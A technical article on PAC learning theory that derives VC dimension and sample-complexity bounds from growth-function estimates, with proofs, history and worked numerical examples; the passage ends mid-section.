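# From growth-function bounds to VC dimension and PAC sample complexity: the standard lemmas and what their logarithms mean

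## Labelings, shattering and sample size: the definitions

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule fitted to a finite set of examples will also do well on new cases. One of its oldest questions is how many examples an algorithm needs to learn a reliable yes/no classifier. The standard answer starts by counting the different ways the available classifiers can divide any m points into yes and no. If this count grows no faster than a power of m, a few short lemmas give a bound on the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is) and a number of examples that suffices for learning. Some of the logarithms in these bounds reflect how many examples learning requires, while others come from the proof or the choice of learner.

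### Hypotheses and errors

A *hypothesis* is a function h from a set X of possible inputs to the labels 0 and 1, and a *hypothesis class* H is a set of such functions. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical images, with label 1 for an image that shows a certain abnormality. The class might then consist of all neural networks with one fixed architecture. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a simpler example, in which a man has "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and stands between 5'4" and 6'0". Each input is a point in the plane, the true rule is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, and H is the set of all such rectangles.

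Examples are pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, drawn independently from a probability distribution D that is unknown to the learner. The *true error* of a hypothesis h, L_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example from D. Its *empirical error*, L_S(h), is the fraction of the m examples in the sample S that h mislabels. The goal is a low true error, but the learner can compute only the empirical error.

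In the *realizable* setting, some hypothesis in H has true error zero. The *agnostic* setting drops this assumption, and the learner has to come within ε of the best true error in the class. Either label noise or a true rule outside H makes a problem agnostic. Ben-David and colleagues study an intermediate case, where noiseless labels come from a fixed function outside the class.

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is any rule that outputs a hypothesis in H with the fewest errors on the sample. In the realizable setting that minimum is zero, so ERM returns a hypothesis that agrees with every example.

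No learner is certain to achieve a small error, because the sample may be unrepresentative. The usual guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the error is at most ε. Learning with this guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or *PAC learning*. For the rectangles, Blumer and colleagues analyse the learner that returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. Its output always lies inside the true rectangle, so it errs only on the part it leaves uncovered. If the true rectangle has probability below ε, the error is also below ε. Otherwise, we can mark off a strip of probability ε/4 along the inside of each of the true rectangle's four sides. If every strip contains an example, the uncovered part lies within the strips and has probability at most ε. All m examples miss a particular strip with probability at most (1 −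 ε/4)^m ≤ e^(−εm/4), so the chance that they miss at least one of the four is at most 4e^(−εm/4). That is below δ once m exceeds (4/ε) ln(4/δ). For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, 480 men are enough, whatever the distribution of heights and weights.

Here ln is the natural logarithm and log is the base-2 logarithm, so log 2^m = m and the logarithm of a count is a number of bits.

### The best learner and every ERM

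The sample complexity of a learner is the smallest number of examples from which its guarantee holds for every distribution D (in the realizable setting, for every realizable D). A class has two sample complexities, and Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, define them side by side:

- The *PAC sample complexity* is the infimum over all learners, that is, what the best learner of any kind needs.
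- The *ERM sample complexity* is the supremum over all ERMs, that is, the number of examples after which every ERM meets the guarantee.

The first can never exceed the second. Unlike an ERM, the best learner also need not output a member of H. Hanneke's learner, from *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), takes a majority vote among many hypotheses, and that vote may be a function outside H.

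We take the worst ERM because several hypotheses usually tie for the fewest errors on the sample. Suppose H consists of the intervals on the line, with label 1 inside and 0 outside, and every example in the sample has label 0. One ERM returns an interval far away from all the data. Another returns an interval that fills most of the largest gap between two neighbouring sample points. Both have empirical error zero, but their true errors may differ a good deal. A theorem about ERM in general has to cover both. The rectangle argument above covers only the ERM that fits most tightly.

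For yes/no labels, the classical bounds quoted by Daniely and colleagues show that the two sample complexities differ in the realizable setting by at most a factor of order ln(1/ε). With infinitely many possible labels, there are classes that some ERMs learn and other ERMs never do. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) summarise the binary case in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, using the VC dimension d, defined below. The realizable PAC sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε for every class. The general guarantee for ERM has d·log(1/ε) in place of d, and for some classes the extra log(1/ε) factor is unavoidable. In the agnostic setting, both sample complexities are of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

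The agnostic agreement is a worst-case statement. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) treats the error of the best hypothesis in the class as fixed and constructs a learner that is optimal up to constants for each value of that error. When that error is zero, which is the realizable case, some ERMs do not achieve this optimality.

Both sample complexities measure the number of examples, not computing time, so a class can require few examples even if its ERM is slow to compute. The theorems also require H to satisfy a technical measurability condition, which Blumer and colleagues describe as relatively benign.

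### Labelings, the growth function and the VC dimension

There are infinitely many rectangles, so a bound that multiplies by the number of hypotheses is useless for them. On a given sample, however, two hypotheses that agree at every sample point have the same empirical error, and it makes sense to count them once. Fix points x₁, …, x_m. The *labeling* that h gives them is the list (h(x₁), …, h(x_m)) of zeros and ones. The *growth function* of H is the largest number of different labelings that the class produces on any m points:

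Π(m) = max over x₁, …, x_m of |{(h(x₁), …, h(x_m)) : h ∈ H}|.

It is at most 2^m, the number of lists of m zeros and ones, and at most the number of hypotheses in H.

The definition takes a maximum because the number of possible labelings depends on where the points are. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *Measuring "richness" in H*, count the labelings for classifiers that split the plane along a straight line. If three points lie in a row, these classifiers can produce only six of the eight labelings, since no line separates the middle point from the two outer ones. If the three points form a triangle, they can produce all eight, so Π(3) = 8. For four points in any arrangement, they can produce at most 14 of the 16.

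A class *shatters* a set of points if it produces every labeling of that set. The *VC dimension* d is the size of the largest set the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets. To prove d ≥ 3, it is therefore enough to find one set of three points that the class shatters, while proving d < 4 requires showing that it shatters no set of four. Straight-line classifiers in the plane have d = 3. A class that shatters a set also shatters each of its subsets, so Π(m) = 2^m for m ≤ d and Π(m) < 2^m for m > d. For a finite class, d ≤ log |H|, because shattering d points requires at least 2^d hypotheses.

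Two classes on the real line are simple enough to count by hand.

**Thresholds.** Let h_a(x) = 1 if x ≥ a, and 0 otherwise. When a lies to the left of m distinct points, every point has label 1. As a moves right, the labels change to 0 one at a time. This gives m + 1 labelings wherever the points lie, so Π(m) = m + 1. A single point can have either label, but two points x < x′ cannot have labels 1 and 0 in that order, because h_a never decreases, as Sutherland (2025) observes in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*. Hence d = 1.

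**Intervals.** Let the hypothesis be 1 on [a, b] and 0 elsewhere. On m ordered points the ones must form an unbroken run. A run of a single point can sit in m places, and a longer run has a first and a last point, which allow m(m − 1)/2 choices. Together these make m(m + 1)/2 runs. The labeling with no ones at all adds one more:

Π(m) = 1 + m(m + 1)/2.

This gives Π(2) = 4, so the class shatters any pair of points, and Π(3) = 7, so it shatters no triple, since the labeling 1, 0, 1 is missing. Hence d = 2. Blumer and colleagues extend the argument to unions of up to s intervals, which have d = 2s. These unions cannot shatter 2s + 1 points, because alternating labels that start with 1 would need s + 1 separate intervals.

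| m | Thresholds, m + 1 | Intervals, 1 + m(m + 1)/2 | All labelings, 2^m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,048,576 |

The rectangles of the medium-build example have d = 4. They shatter the midpoints of the four sides of a square, but they cannot shatter any five points. In any set of five, a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point make up at most four points, so at least one is left over. Every rectangle that contains these extreme points also contains any leftover point, so no rectangle can label a leftover point 0 and the rest 1.

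Some classes, such as the convex sets in the plane, have infinite VC dimension. If m points lie on a circle, the convex hull of any subset of them contains none of the other points. Convex sets therefore produce all 2^m labelings of these points, for every m.

### The bound C·m^k

Exact counts like these are rare. For most classes one proves an upper bound of the form

Π(m) ≤ C·m^k for every m ≥ 1,

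with an exponent k and a constant C that do not depend on m. Thresholds satisfy it with k = 1 and C = 2, and intervals with k = 2 and C = 2.

The exponent is usually the number of real parameters that pick out a hypothesis. A threshold has one, the number a, and an interval has two, its endpoints. A half-space in l-dimensional space, the set of points where a₁x₁ + … + a_l·x_l ≥ a_(l+1), has l + 1, as Filmus and colleagues count them. The constant C usually depends on the number s of polynomial conditions in the formula that defines the class and on their largest degree D. For intervals, C = 1 is enough from m = 2 onwards, and only m = 1 requires C = 2. Overestimating C has a limited effect on the sample bounds, because they contain log C rather than C. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, every class of finite VC dimension d has a bound of this form with k = d, though a direct count can give a smaller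 exponent.

In the realizable setting, a hypothesis with true error above ε agrees with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm). If only C·m^k labelings are possible, the probability that some such hypothesis agrees with the whole sample should be about C·m^k times an exponentially small factor. Simply multiplying the two does not prove this, because the labelings depend on the sample, so this step needs a more careful argument. The product goes to zero as m grows, and setting it equal to δ and solving for m gives a sample size with one term for k, one for log C and one for log(1/δ), all divided by ε. The same bound on labelings also limits the VC dimension, because a shattered set of d points has 2^d labelings and so 2^d ≤ C·d^k.

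### Origins

The theory began in Moscow in the autumn of 1962 with a finite list of N decision rules. In *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (2015), Alexey Chervonenkis describes the first problem he and Vladimir Vapnik worked on, in which a teacher labels examples by one of the rules and the machine eliminates every rule that disagrees. They hoped that about log N well-chosen examples would leave only the true rule, but a simple case refuted this. It has N − 1 objects, one rule for each object that accepts only that object, and a last rule that rejects everything. If the teacher uses the last rule, each example eliminates only one other rule, so the teacher has to show all N − 1 objects.

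In March 1963 they began to treat the examples as random and to count any rule with error below a small κ as a success. A bad rule fits all l examples with probability less than (1 − κ)^l. In a class of N rules, the probability that some bad rule fits them all is therefore less than N(1 − κ)^l, so a number of examples proportional to ln N is enough. But N still had to be finite, which for linear rules meant restricting the inputs to a discrete set. In the summer of 1966 they removed this restriction by replacing the unknown distribution with a second sample as long as the first. Even an infinite class produces only finitely many labelings of the two samples together, so the argument for finite classes applies. By Chervonenkis's account, the growth function dates from the same day as this idea.

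*The uniform convergence of frequencies of the appearance of events* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1968), a three-page note, announced the results. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) notes that its introduction already mentions learning algorithms and that it gives the growth function for three families of events, including half-spaces. The note states the central combinatorial theorem without proof and does not explicitly define the VC dimension. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) gave the proofs. Its theorem shows that a growth function either equals 2^m for every m or never exceeds m^n + 1, where n is the smallest size at which the class shatters no set. This n equals d + 1, where d is the VC dimension, so the exponent is one larger than necessary.

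Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, approached the subject from the theory of computation and asked which classes of Boolean formulas a machine can learn in polynomial time under an arbitrary distribution of examples. He used a single parameter h in place of ε and δ, requiring the output to have error at most 1/h with probability at least 1 − 1/h, and remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. Five years later, Blumer and colleagues joined the two lines of work by proving that, ignoring computing time, a class is learnable in Valiant's sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. They also proved that any rule that returns a hypothesis from such a class consistent with the sample will learn the class.

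## From a count of labelings to a bound on error: the second-sample argument

A single hypothesis with true error above ε fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For a finite class, the *union bound* (the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities) then gives

Pr[some h in H has true error above ε and no errors on the sample] ≤ |H|(1 − ε)^m ≤ |H|·e^(−εm).

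Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1989), in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, set the last expression equal to δ and obtain m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ). For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, a class of a million hypotheses needs 369 examples, and a class of a trillion needs 645. The bound applies simultaneously to all hypotheses that agree with the sample, so it holds for every ERM.

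For an infinite class, we can't simply replace |H| with Π(m), because the factor (1 − ε)^m applies only to a hypothesis fixed before the data arrive. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, makes the same point about ERM in general, that a hypothesis chosen for its low error on the sample probably does better there than on fresh examples.

The repair also fails for a more basic reason. All hypotheses that agree with the sample, good or bad, give it the same labeling, the correct one. If counting labelings on the sample were enough, this count of one would give a failure probability of (1 − ε)^m for every class, including classes of infinite VC dimension that no learner can learn. A bad hypothesis that fits the sample differs from the true rule only at points outside the sample, so the proof has to bring in such points.

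### The proof in the realizable case

The classical bound, in the form that Blumer and colleagues prove, is

Pr[some h in H has true error above ε and no errors on the sample] ≤ 2·Π(2m)·2^(−εm/2).

The proof below assumes m ≥ 8/ε. It follows theirs, but swaps points in pairs instead of using all orderings of the points. A hypothesis is *bad* if its true error is above ε. Let A be the event that some bad hypothesis makes no errors on the sample S.

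Suppose that after S we draw a second sample T of m fresh examples from the same distribution. The learner never sees T, which exists only in the proof and is often called a ghost sample. Let B be the event that some bad hypothesis makes no errors on S and at least εm/2 errors on T. We first show that Pr[A] ≤ 2·Pr[B].

Suppose A has occurred, and pick one bad hypothesis that fits S. This choice depends on S alone, and T is independent of S, so for the purposes of T we have a fixed hypothesis with some true error p > ε. The number of errors it makes on T has mean pm and variance at most pm. Fewer than εm/2 errors would be more than pm/2 below the mean, and by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of that is at most

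pm/(pm/2)² = 4/(pm) < 4/(εm) ≤ 1/2.

The proof uses m ≥ 8/ε only in the last inequality. Therefore, whenever A occurs, B also occurs with probability at least 1/2, so Pr[B] ≥ Pr[A]/2.

Next, we pair the i-th point of S with the i-th point of T. All 2m points are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging the two points of a pair does not change the joint distribution. For each pair, we flip a fair coin and exchange the points if it shows heads. These exchanges do not change the probability of B. We can therefore fix the 2m points, compute the probability of B over the coin flips alone, and then average over the points.

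With the points fixed, the class produces at most Π(2m) labelings of them. This list does not depend on the coins, because the coins are flipped after the list is fixed. The failed repair lacked this independence.

If a labeling from the list is wrong on both points of some pair, S contains an error however the coin falls, so that labeling cannot cause B. Otherwise, it is wrong on exactly one point in each of n pairs and right on both points in the rest. S is then free of errors only if all n coins send the mislabeled point to T, which happens with probability 2^(−n). Event B also requires at least εm/2 errors on T, so n must be at least εm/2, and the labeling causes B with probability at most 2^(−εm/2). With ε = 0.1 and m = 400, this bound is 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

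The union bound over the list gives Pr[B] ≤ Π(2m)·2^(−εm/2), and the factor 2 from the comparison of A with B completes the proof.

Blumer and colleagues average over all (2m)! orderings of the points instead of over pairwise exchanges. If n of the 2m points are wrong, the fraction of orderings that put all of them in the second half is a product of n factors (m − i)/(2m − i), each at most 1/2, which gives the same bound. They also remove the condition m ≥ 8/ε. When m is below 2/ε, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the bound holds trivially. Between 2/ε and 8/ε, they use the exact binomial formula instead of Chebyshev's inequality. This middle range hardly matters, because the right-hand side exceeds 1 there too unless the class has fewer than eight labelings of 2m points.

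### What each step loses

Thresholds show how loose the bound can be, because we can also bound their failure probability directly. A bad threshold that fits the sample lies to the left or right of the true one, and the interval between them has probability above ε and contains no examples. Each side contributes at most (1 − ε)^m, so the failure probability is at most 2(1 − ε)^m ≤ 2e^(−εm). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 106 examples are enough. The general bound, with Π(2m) = 2m + 1, first falls below 0.01 at m = 726, nearly seven times as many.

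A factor of 2/ln 2, about 2.9, comes from the exponent, since 2^(−εm/2) is only e^(−0.35εm). Event B requires half the expected number of errors on T, which doubles the number of examples. Each of those errors contributes a factor of 1/2 to the probability, instead of the 1/e in the direct calculation, which accounts for the remaining factor of 1.44. The factor of 2 in front adds only 2/ε examples, here 40. Counting labelings of 2m points instead of m also adds little, about 2k/ε examples if the growth function is of order m^k.

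Most of the remaining loss comes from the union bound over labelings. At m = 726 this bound adds 1,453 probabilities as if no two labelings could fail together, although neighbouring thresholds nearly always do. This is the only step that can change the order of growth of the sample size in ε, because it introduces log Π(2m), and therefore a logarithm of m. For thresholds, that logarithm comes only from the method of proof, since the direct bound has none.

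Part of the loss in the exponent is easy to recover. If B requires εm − √(2εm) errors on T instead of εm/2, Chebyshev's inequality still gives a probability of at least 1/2, and the bound becomes 2·Π(2m)·2^(−εm + √(2εm)). For the thresholds, this lowers 726 to 493.

Shawe-Taylor and colleagues go further and make the second sample longer than the first. If T has t points, a bad hypothesis makes about εt errors there. The chance that n errors scattered over all m + t points all land in T is at most (t/(m + t))^n ≤ e^(−nm/(m+t)). With n near εt and t much larger than m, this is close to e^(−εm), the rate for a single fixed hypothesis. In exchange, the union now runs over the labelings of m + t points. They let t grow roughly like εm²/d, where d is the VC dimension, and for d ≥ 2 and m ≥ 4d/ε they arrive at a failure probability below

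2·(em/d)^(2d)·ε^d·e^(−εm + 2√(2d)).

### Comparing the published constants

Shawe-Taylor and colleagues report that their sample size improves on David Haussler's 1988 figure, (4/ε)(2d·log(13/ε) + log(2/δ)), by a factor of about 4·log e, or 5.8. The exact factor they state is 4(1 − √ε)·log e, which is 4.5 at ε = 0.05. Blumer and colleagues had meanwhile replaced Haussler's sum with the larger of two terms, which gives a smaller sample size.

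The table shows how much of this gain is due to the longer second sample when d = 4 (the rectangles of the medium-build example), ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Its last column gives the smallest m, found numerically, at which each probability bound falls to δ. For the classical bound, this calculation uses the Sauer–Shelah lemma in the form Π(2m) ≤ (2em/d)^d.

| Source | Published sample size | Value | Smallest m from the probability bound itself |
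|---|---|---|---|
| Blumer and colleagues | larger of (4/ε)·log(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log(13/ε) | 5,135 | 2,148 |
| Shawe-Taylor and colleagues | (2d·ln(6/ε) + ln(2/δ))/(ε(1 − √ε)) | 1,124 | 1,028 |

Haussler's formula gives 5,746. The published sample sizes therefore differ by a factor of four to five, but the probability bounds behind them differ by a factor of only about two. The rest of the improvement comes from more careful algebra in solving for m. Both solved values apply to every ERM, and both are well above the 480 examples that suffice for the tightest-fitting rectangle.

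Filmus and colleagues start from a smaller expression, Π(2m)·e^(−εm/2), which they call standard and do not prove. It lacks the classical bound's factor of 2 and has base e instead of 2. The classical proof does not establish this bound. The modified event B does, but only for m ≥ 33/ε, where 2·Π(2m)·2^(−εm + √(2εm)) is smaller than their expression. Their sample-size result still holds, because they take base-2 logarithms in the next line and so solve the condition for 2^(−εm/2). Including the missing factor of 2 would add only 2/ε examples. The classical form is the one to use for calculating actual numbers at any m.

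### The agnostic bound

Without a perfect hypothesis in the class, ERM returns a hypothesis that makes some errors on the sample, and it is no longer enough to rule out bad hypotheses with none. Instead we need every empirical error in the class to be close to the corresponding true error. Vapnik and Chervonenkis posed their 1971 problem in this form, as the convergence of relative frequencies to probabilities uniformly over a whole class of events. For m ≥ 2/ε² the second-sample argument gives

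Pr[some h in H has |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| > ε] ≤ 4·Π(2m)·e^(−ε²m/8).

If no gap between true and empirical error exceeds ε, the ERM hypothesis has true error at most 2ε above that of the best hypothesis in the class. This is because the ERM hypothesis has true error at most ε above its empirical error, which is no larger than the best hypothesis's empirical error, and the latter is at most ε above the best hypothesis's true error. To guarantee an excess error of at most ε, we therefore replace ε with ε/2, and the exponent becomes −ε²m/32.

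The steps are the same as before. Suppose some hypothesis has a gap above ε on S. Its empirical error on T has variance at most 1/(4m), so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within ε/2 of the true error with probability at least 1/2 when m ≥ 2/ε². In that case, the empirical errors on S and T differ by more than ε/2. Now fix the 2m points, exchange the pairs at random and consider one labeling. A pair matters only if the labeling is wrong on exactly one of its two points. If there are n such pairs, the number of errors on T minus the number on S is a sum of n independent steps of +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality, this sum exceeds u in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−u²/(2n)). Here u = εm/2 and n is at most m, so the probability is at most 2e^(−ε²m/8). A union bound over the labelings and the factor 2 from comparing S with T complete the proof.

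The same inequality shows why the sample size grows like 1/ε in the realizable case and 1/ε² in the agnostic case. In the realizable proof, the hypothesis makes no errors on S, so all n steps must go in the same direction. Then u = n, and u²/(2n) = n/2 is at least εm/4, which is linear in ε. The exact count, 2^(−n), gives a slightly better bound. In the agnostic case, a hypothesis with true error near 1/2 can be wrong on exactly one point in about half of all pairs. A sum of that many random steps is typically of order √m, and the bad event occurs if the sum reaches just εm/2. To make this unlikely, εm must be large compared with √m, which requires m of order 1/ε².

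The square of ε appears when the learner has to estimate error rates much larger than ε to within ±ε. Noisy labels alone do not produce it. Blumer and colleagues adapt a theorem of Vapnik's to random labels and bound the probability that some hypothesis with true error above ε has an empirical error of at most half its true error. Their bound is 8·Π(2m)·e^(−εm/16), in which ε is not squared.

For a finite class of M hypotheses, Seldin applies Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis's true error exceeds its empirical error by less than √(ln(M/δ)/(2m)). If we call this gap ε, the failure probability is M·e^(−2ε²m). The second-sample argument reduces the exponent from 2ε²m to ε²m/8, so matching the direct bound's exponent takes 16 times as many examples, compared with 2.9 times in the realizable case. The union over labelings again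 adds a logarithm of m, which chaining removes by replacing the single union bound with a series of finer ones.

A variant of the proof bounds the expected value of the largest gap in the class instead of a probability. Krapp and Wirth (2024), in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*, show that this expected value is at most (6 + 2√(ln Π(2m)))/√(2m). Markov's inequality then gives that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap is at most 1/δ times this bound. This is enough for their purpose of proving that a class is learnable without giving explicit sample sizes. It is a poor sample bound, because moving from 90% to 99% confidence multiplies the number of examples by at least 100, while the exponential bound adds about (8/ε²) ln 10.

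### The measurability condition

Both proofs assign probabilities to events of the form "some hypothesis in H does such and such". For an uncountable class, such an event is an uncountable union, which may not be measurable even if every event in the union is. Blumer and colleagues call a class *well-behaved* if the events A and B are measurable for every sample size, distribution, ε and Borel true rule. Borel sets are those built from open sets by countable set operations, and they include practically every set that arises in applications.

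Without this condition the theorem can fail. Blumer and colleagues give an example that assumes the Continuum Hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. Under this hypothesis, the points of [0, 1] can be ordered so that only countably many come before any given point. Let H contain the empty set and, for each point, the set of that point and all later ones. These sets are nested, so no two points can have both the labels 1, 0 and the labels 0, 1, and the VC dimension is 1. Let the true rule label everything 0 and let the distribution be uniform. One ERM returns the largest set in H that contains no sample point. This set gives no errors on the sample, but it omits only countably many points, so it has probability 1 and the true error is 1 for every sample size.

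The proof fails at the step that exchanges points between S and T, even when m = 1. Let x be the point in S and x′ the point in T, and let B be the event that x′ comes after x in the order. If we fix x and draw x′, B has probability 1, because all but countably many points come after x. If we fix x′ and draw x, B has probability 0, because all but countably many points come after x′. These two calculations would have to give the same probability if B were measurable, so B is not measurable.

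Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, construct an example using only the standard axioms. They replace the ordered points with a growing chain of Borel sets, each of probability zero, whose union fits inside no measurable set of probability below 1. The true rule labels everything 1, and the ERM returns the first set in the chain that contains all the examples. They note that other learners may still succeed on this class. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, had shown that under Martin's Axiom, an assumption weaker than the Continuum Hypothesis, every class of finite VC dimension has some successful learner. His learner puts the hypotheses in a suitable order and returns the first one that agrees with the sample, so it is also an ERM. The measurability condition therefore extends the guarantee from a well-chosen ERM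 to every ERM.

Blumer and colleagues prove that a class is well-behaved if it has a countable subclass such that every hypothesis in the class is the pointwise limit of a sequence from the subclass. Rectangles and half-spaces have this property because we can approximate their parameters by rational numbers. The property is not necessary, because the class of all single points in [0, 1] lacks it and is still well-behaved.

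A more general test suits classes with real parameters. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, shows that the realizable proof works if the bad event on the two samples differs from a measurable event only by part of a set of probability zero. This holds whenever the parameters and inputs range over ordinary spaces such as ℝ^k and the set of pairs (parameter, input) with label 1 is a Borel set. The triples of a parameter and two samples for which the hypothesis meets the bad event's condition then form a Borel set. The bad event is the projection of this set onto the samples, and by a classical theorem such projections are measurable up to a set of probability zero. Any class defined by a formula with finitely many polynomial conditions passes this test. Gupta has checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean 4.

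Krapp and Wirth's agnostic proof requires the largest gap between true and empirical error, and the largest gap between the empirical errors on the two samples, to be measurable. They show that both are measurable for every class definable in an o-minimal structure over the real numbers, provided that the probability spaces are complete. A probability space is complete if every subset of an event of probability zero is itself an event. In an o-minimal structure, every subset of the real line that a formula can define is a finite union of points and intervals. The result covers classes defined by formulas with quantifiers and exponentials, including neural networks that use the common ReLU and sigmoid activation functions.

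## Solving for the VC dimension and the sample size

The growth bound Π(m) ≤ C·m^k limits both the VC dimension and the number of examples that ERM needs. Each limit comes from an inequality with the unknown on both sides, and the same lemma solves both. For a shattered set of d points, taking logarithms of 2^d ≤ C·d^k gives d ≤ log C + k·log d. For the sample size, m must exceed an expression that contains k·log(2m).

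### The self-bounding lemma

For x ≥ 1, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 1, the lemma in the form that Filmus and colleagues prove is:

if x ≤ a + b·log x, then x ≤ 2a + 4b·log 4b.

If x ≤ 2a, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise a < x/2, so x < x/2 + b·log x, which means x < 2b·log x. This can't hold for large x, because log x/x decreases once x is above e. It already fails at x₀ = 4b·log 4b. To see this, write

log x₀ = log 4b + log(log 4b) ≤ 2·log 4b,

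where the last step uses log u ≤ u with u = 4b. Multiplying by 2b gives 2b·log x₀ ≤ x₀. Since x₀ is at least 8, the inequality x < 2b·log x fails at every point from x₀ onwards, and therefore x < x₀.

The proof gives a slightly stronger bound than the statement, namely that x is at most the larger of 2a and 4b·log 4b. Their sum is more convenient in later formulas but can be nearly twice as large.

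For sample sizes we need the converse, a value of x large enough to guarantee x ≥ a + b·log x. Any x that is at least 2a and at least 4b·log 4b is large enough, because a and b·log x are then each at most x/2. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove this direction of the lemma with natural logarithms in *Understanding Machine Learning*, showing that x ≥ 2a + 4b·ln 2b guarantees x ≥ a + b·ln x.

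### The VC dimension

Let d be the VC dimension of a class with Π(m) ≤ C·m^k for every m ≥ 1, where C ≥ 1 and k ≥ 1. If d = 0, any bound holds. Otherwise d ≤ log C + k·log d, and the lemma with a = log C and b = k gives

d ≤ 2·log C + 4k·log 4k.

The first term comes from the constant in the growth bound, and the second comes from the factor d^k. If C is small, d can be as large as a multiple of k·log k, so log d is about log k and k·log d is about k·log k.

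This bound is useful for any theorem stated in terms of the VC dimension. For example, the agnostic sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² for every ERM, so substituting the bound for d gives a sample size of order (log C + k·log 4k + log(1/δ))/ε². For realizable ERM, it is better to use the growth function directly.

### The number of examples for ERM

The classical bound on the failure probability is 2·Π(2m)·2^(−εm/2). We replace Π(2m) with C·(2m)^k and require the result to be at most δ. In logarithms, this is

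εm/2 ≥ 1 + log C + log(1/δ) + k·log(2m).

Let x = εm/2, so that 2m = 4x/ε. The condition becomes x ≥ a + k·log x with

a = log C + log(2/δ) + k·log(4/ε).

By the converse form of the lemma, x = 2a + 4k·log 4k is large enough. Multiplying by 2/ε, we find that every ERM meets the guarantee once

m ≥ (4/ε)·(log C + log(2/δ) + k·log(4/ε) + 2k·log 4k).

For ε ≤ 1/2, this is O((k·log(k/ε) + log C + log(1/δ))/ε).

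All the terms have a factor 1/ε because the exponent in the error bound is proportional to εm. The term log C comes from the union bound over labelings, where C takes the place of the number of hypotheses in a finite class. The term log(1/δ) comes from requiring the failure probability to be at most δ. The remaining term, k·log(k/ε), arises because the union bound runs over the labelings of 2m points, which adds k·log(2m) to the condition. Since m must be at least of order k/ε for the bound to be useful, log m contains both log k and log(1/ε). Whether the k·log(1/ε) part is necessary depends on the class and on the choice of ERM.

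In the agnostic case, applying the same steps to 4·Π(2m)·e^(−ε²m/32) gives a sample size of O((k·log(k/ε) + log C + log(1/δ))/ε²). For small ε, this is worse than the agnostic bound derived from the VC dimension d, where chaining removes the log(1/ε) factor.

### A worked example

Take k = 3, C = 10⁶ and ε = δ = 0.01. Then log C = 19.9 and 4k·log 4k = 12·log 12 = 43.0, so the VC bound is 2·log C + 4k·log 4k = 39.9 + 43.0 = 82.9, and d is at most 82. The larger of the two terms alone gives d ≤ 43. Solving 2^d ≤ 10⁶·d³ directly gives d ≤ 35. The inequality holds at d = 35, where the right-hand side has logarithm 19.9 + 15.4 = 35.3, but fails at d = 36, where the logarithm is only 35.4. More than half of the 82 therefore comes from the way the lemma solves the inequality.

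The sample sizes show a similar loss. The formula above gives 30,007 examples, and using the larger of 2a and 4k·log 4k instead of their sum gives 21,403. The smallest m at which the classical bound itself falls to 0.01 is 14,404. At that m, the number of examples each term on the right of the condition accounts for is the term's value multiplied by 2/ε = 200. The table splits k·log(2m) into k·log(1/ε) and k·log(2εm).

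| Term | Source | Value | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor 2 from comparing the two samples | 1.0 | 200 | 1% |
| log C | constant in the growth bound | 19.9 | 3,986 | 28% |
| log(1/δ) | required confidence | 6.6 | 1,329 | 9% |
| k·log(1/ε) | labelings of 2m points | 19.9 | 3,986 | 28% |
| k·log(2εm) | labelings of 2m points | 24.5 | 4,902 | 34% |

The rows for log C and k·log(1/ε) are equal only by coincidence, because 100³ = 10⁶. The last row becomes k·log k in the general formula. Here εm is 144, far above k = 3, because log C and the other terms have already made the sample large.

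Squaring C, from a million to a trillion, raises the number of examples from 14,404 to 18,612, an increase of 29%. Of the additional 4,208 examples, 3,986 come directly from the doubling of log C and the other 222 from the slightly larger log(2m). The exact limit on the VC dimension rises from 35 to 57. Doubling k to 6 while keeping C at a million raises the number of examples to 24,190. That is an increase of 9,786, more than twice the increase from squaring C. A crude estimate of C is therefore acceptable, but k should be as small as possible.

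We would also need more examples if we derived the sample size from the VC dimension, because the exponent in the union bound would rise from 3 to 35. If all we know is d = 35, the Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds the growth function by (em/35)^35, and the classical bound then requires about 98,900 examples.

### Where k·log k comes from

The k·log k term is often an artefact of writing the growth bound as C·m^k. Many growth bounds arise in the normalised form

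Π(m) ≤ (A·m/k)^k for every m ≥ k.

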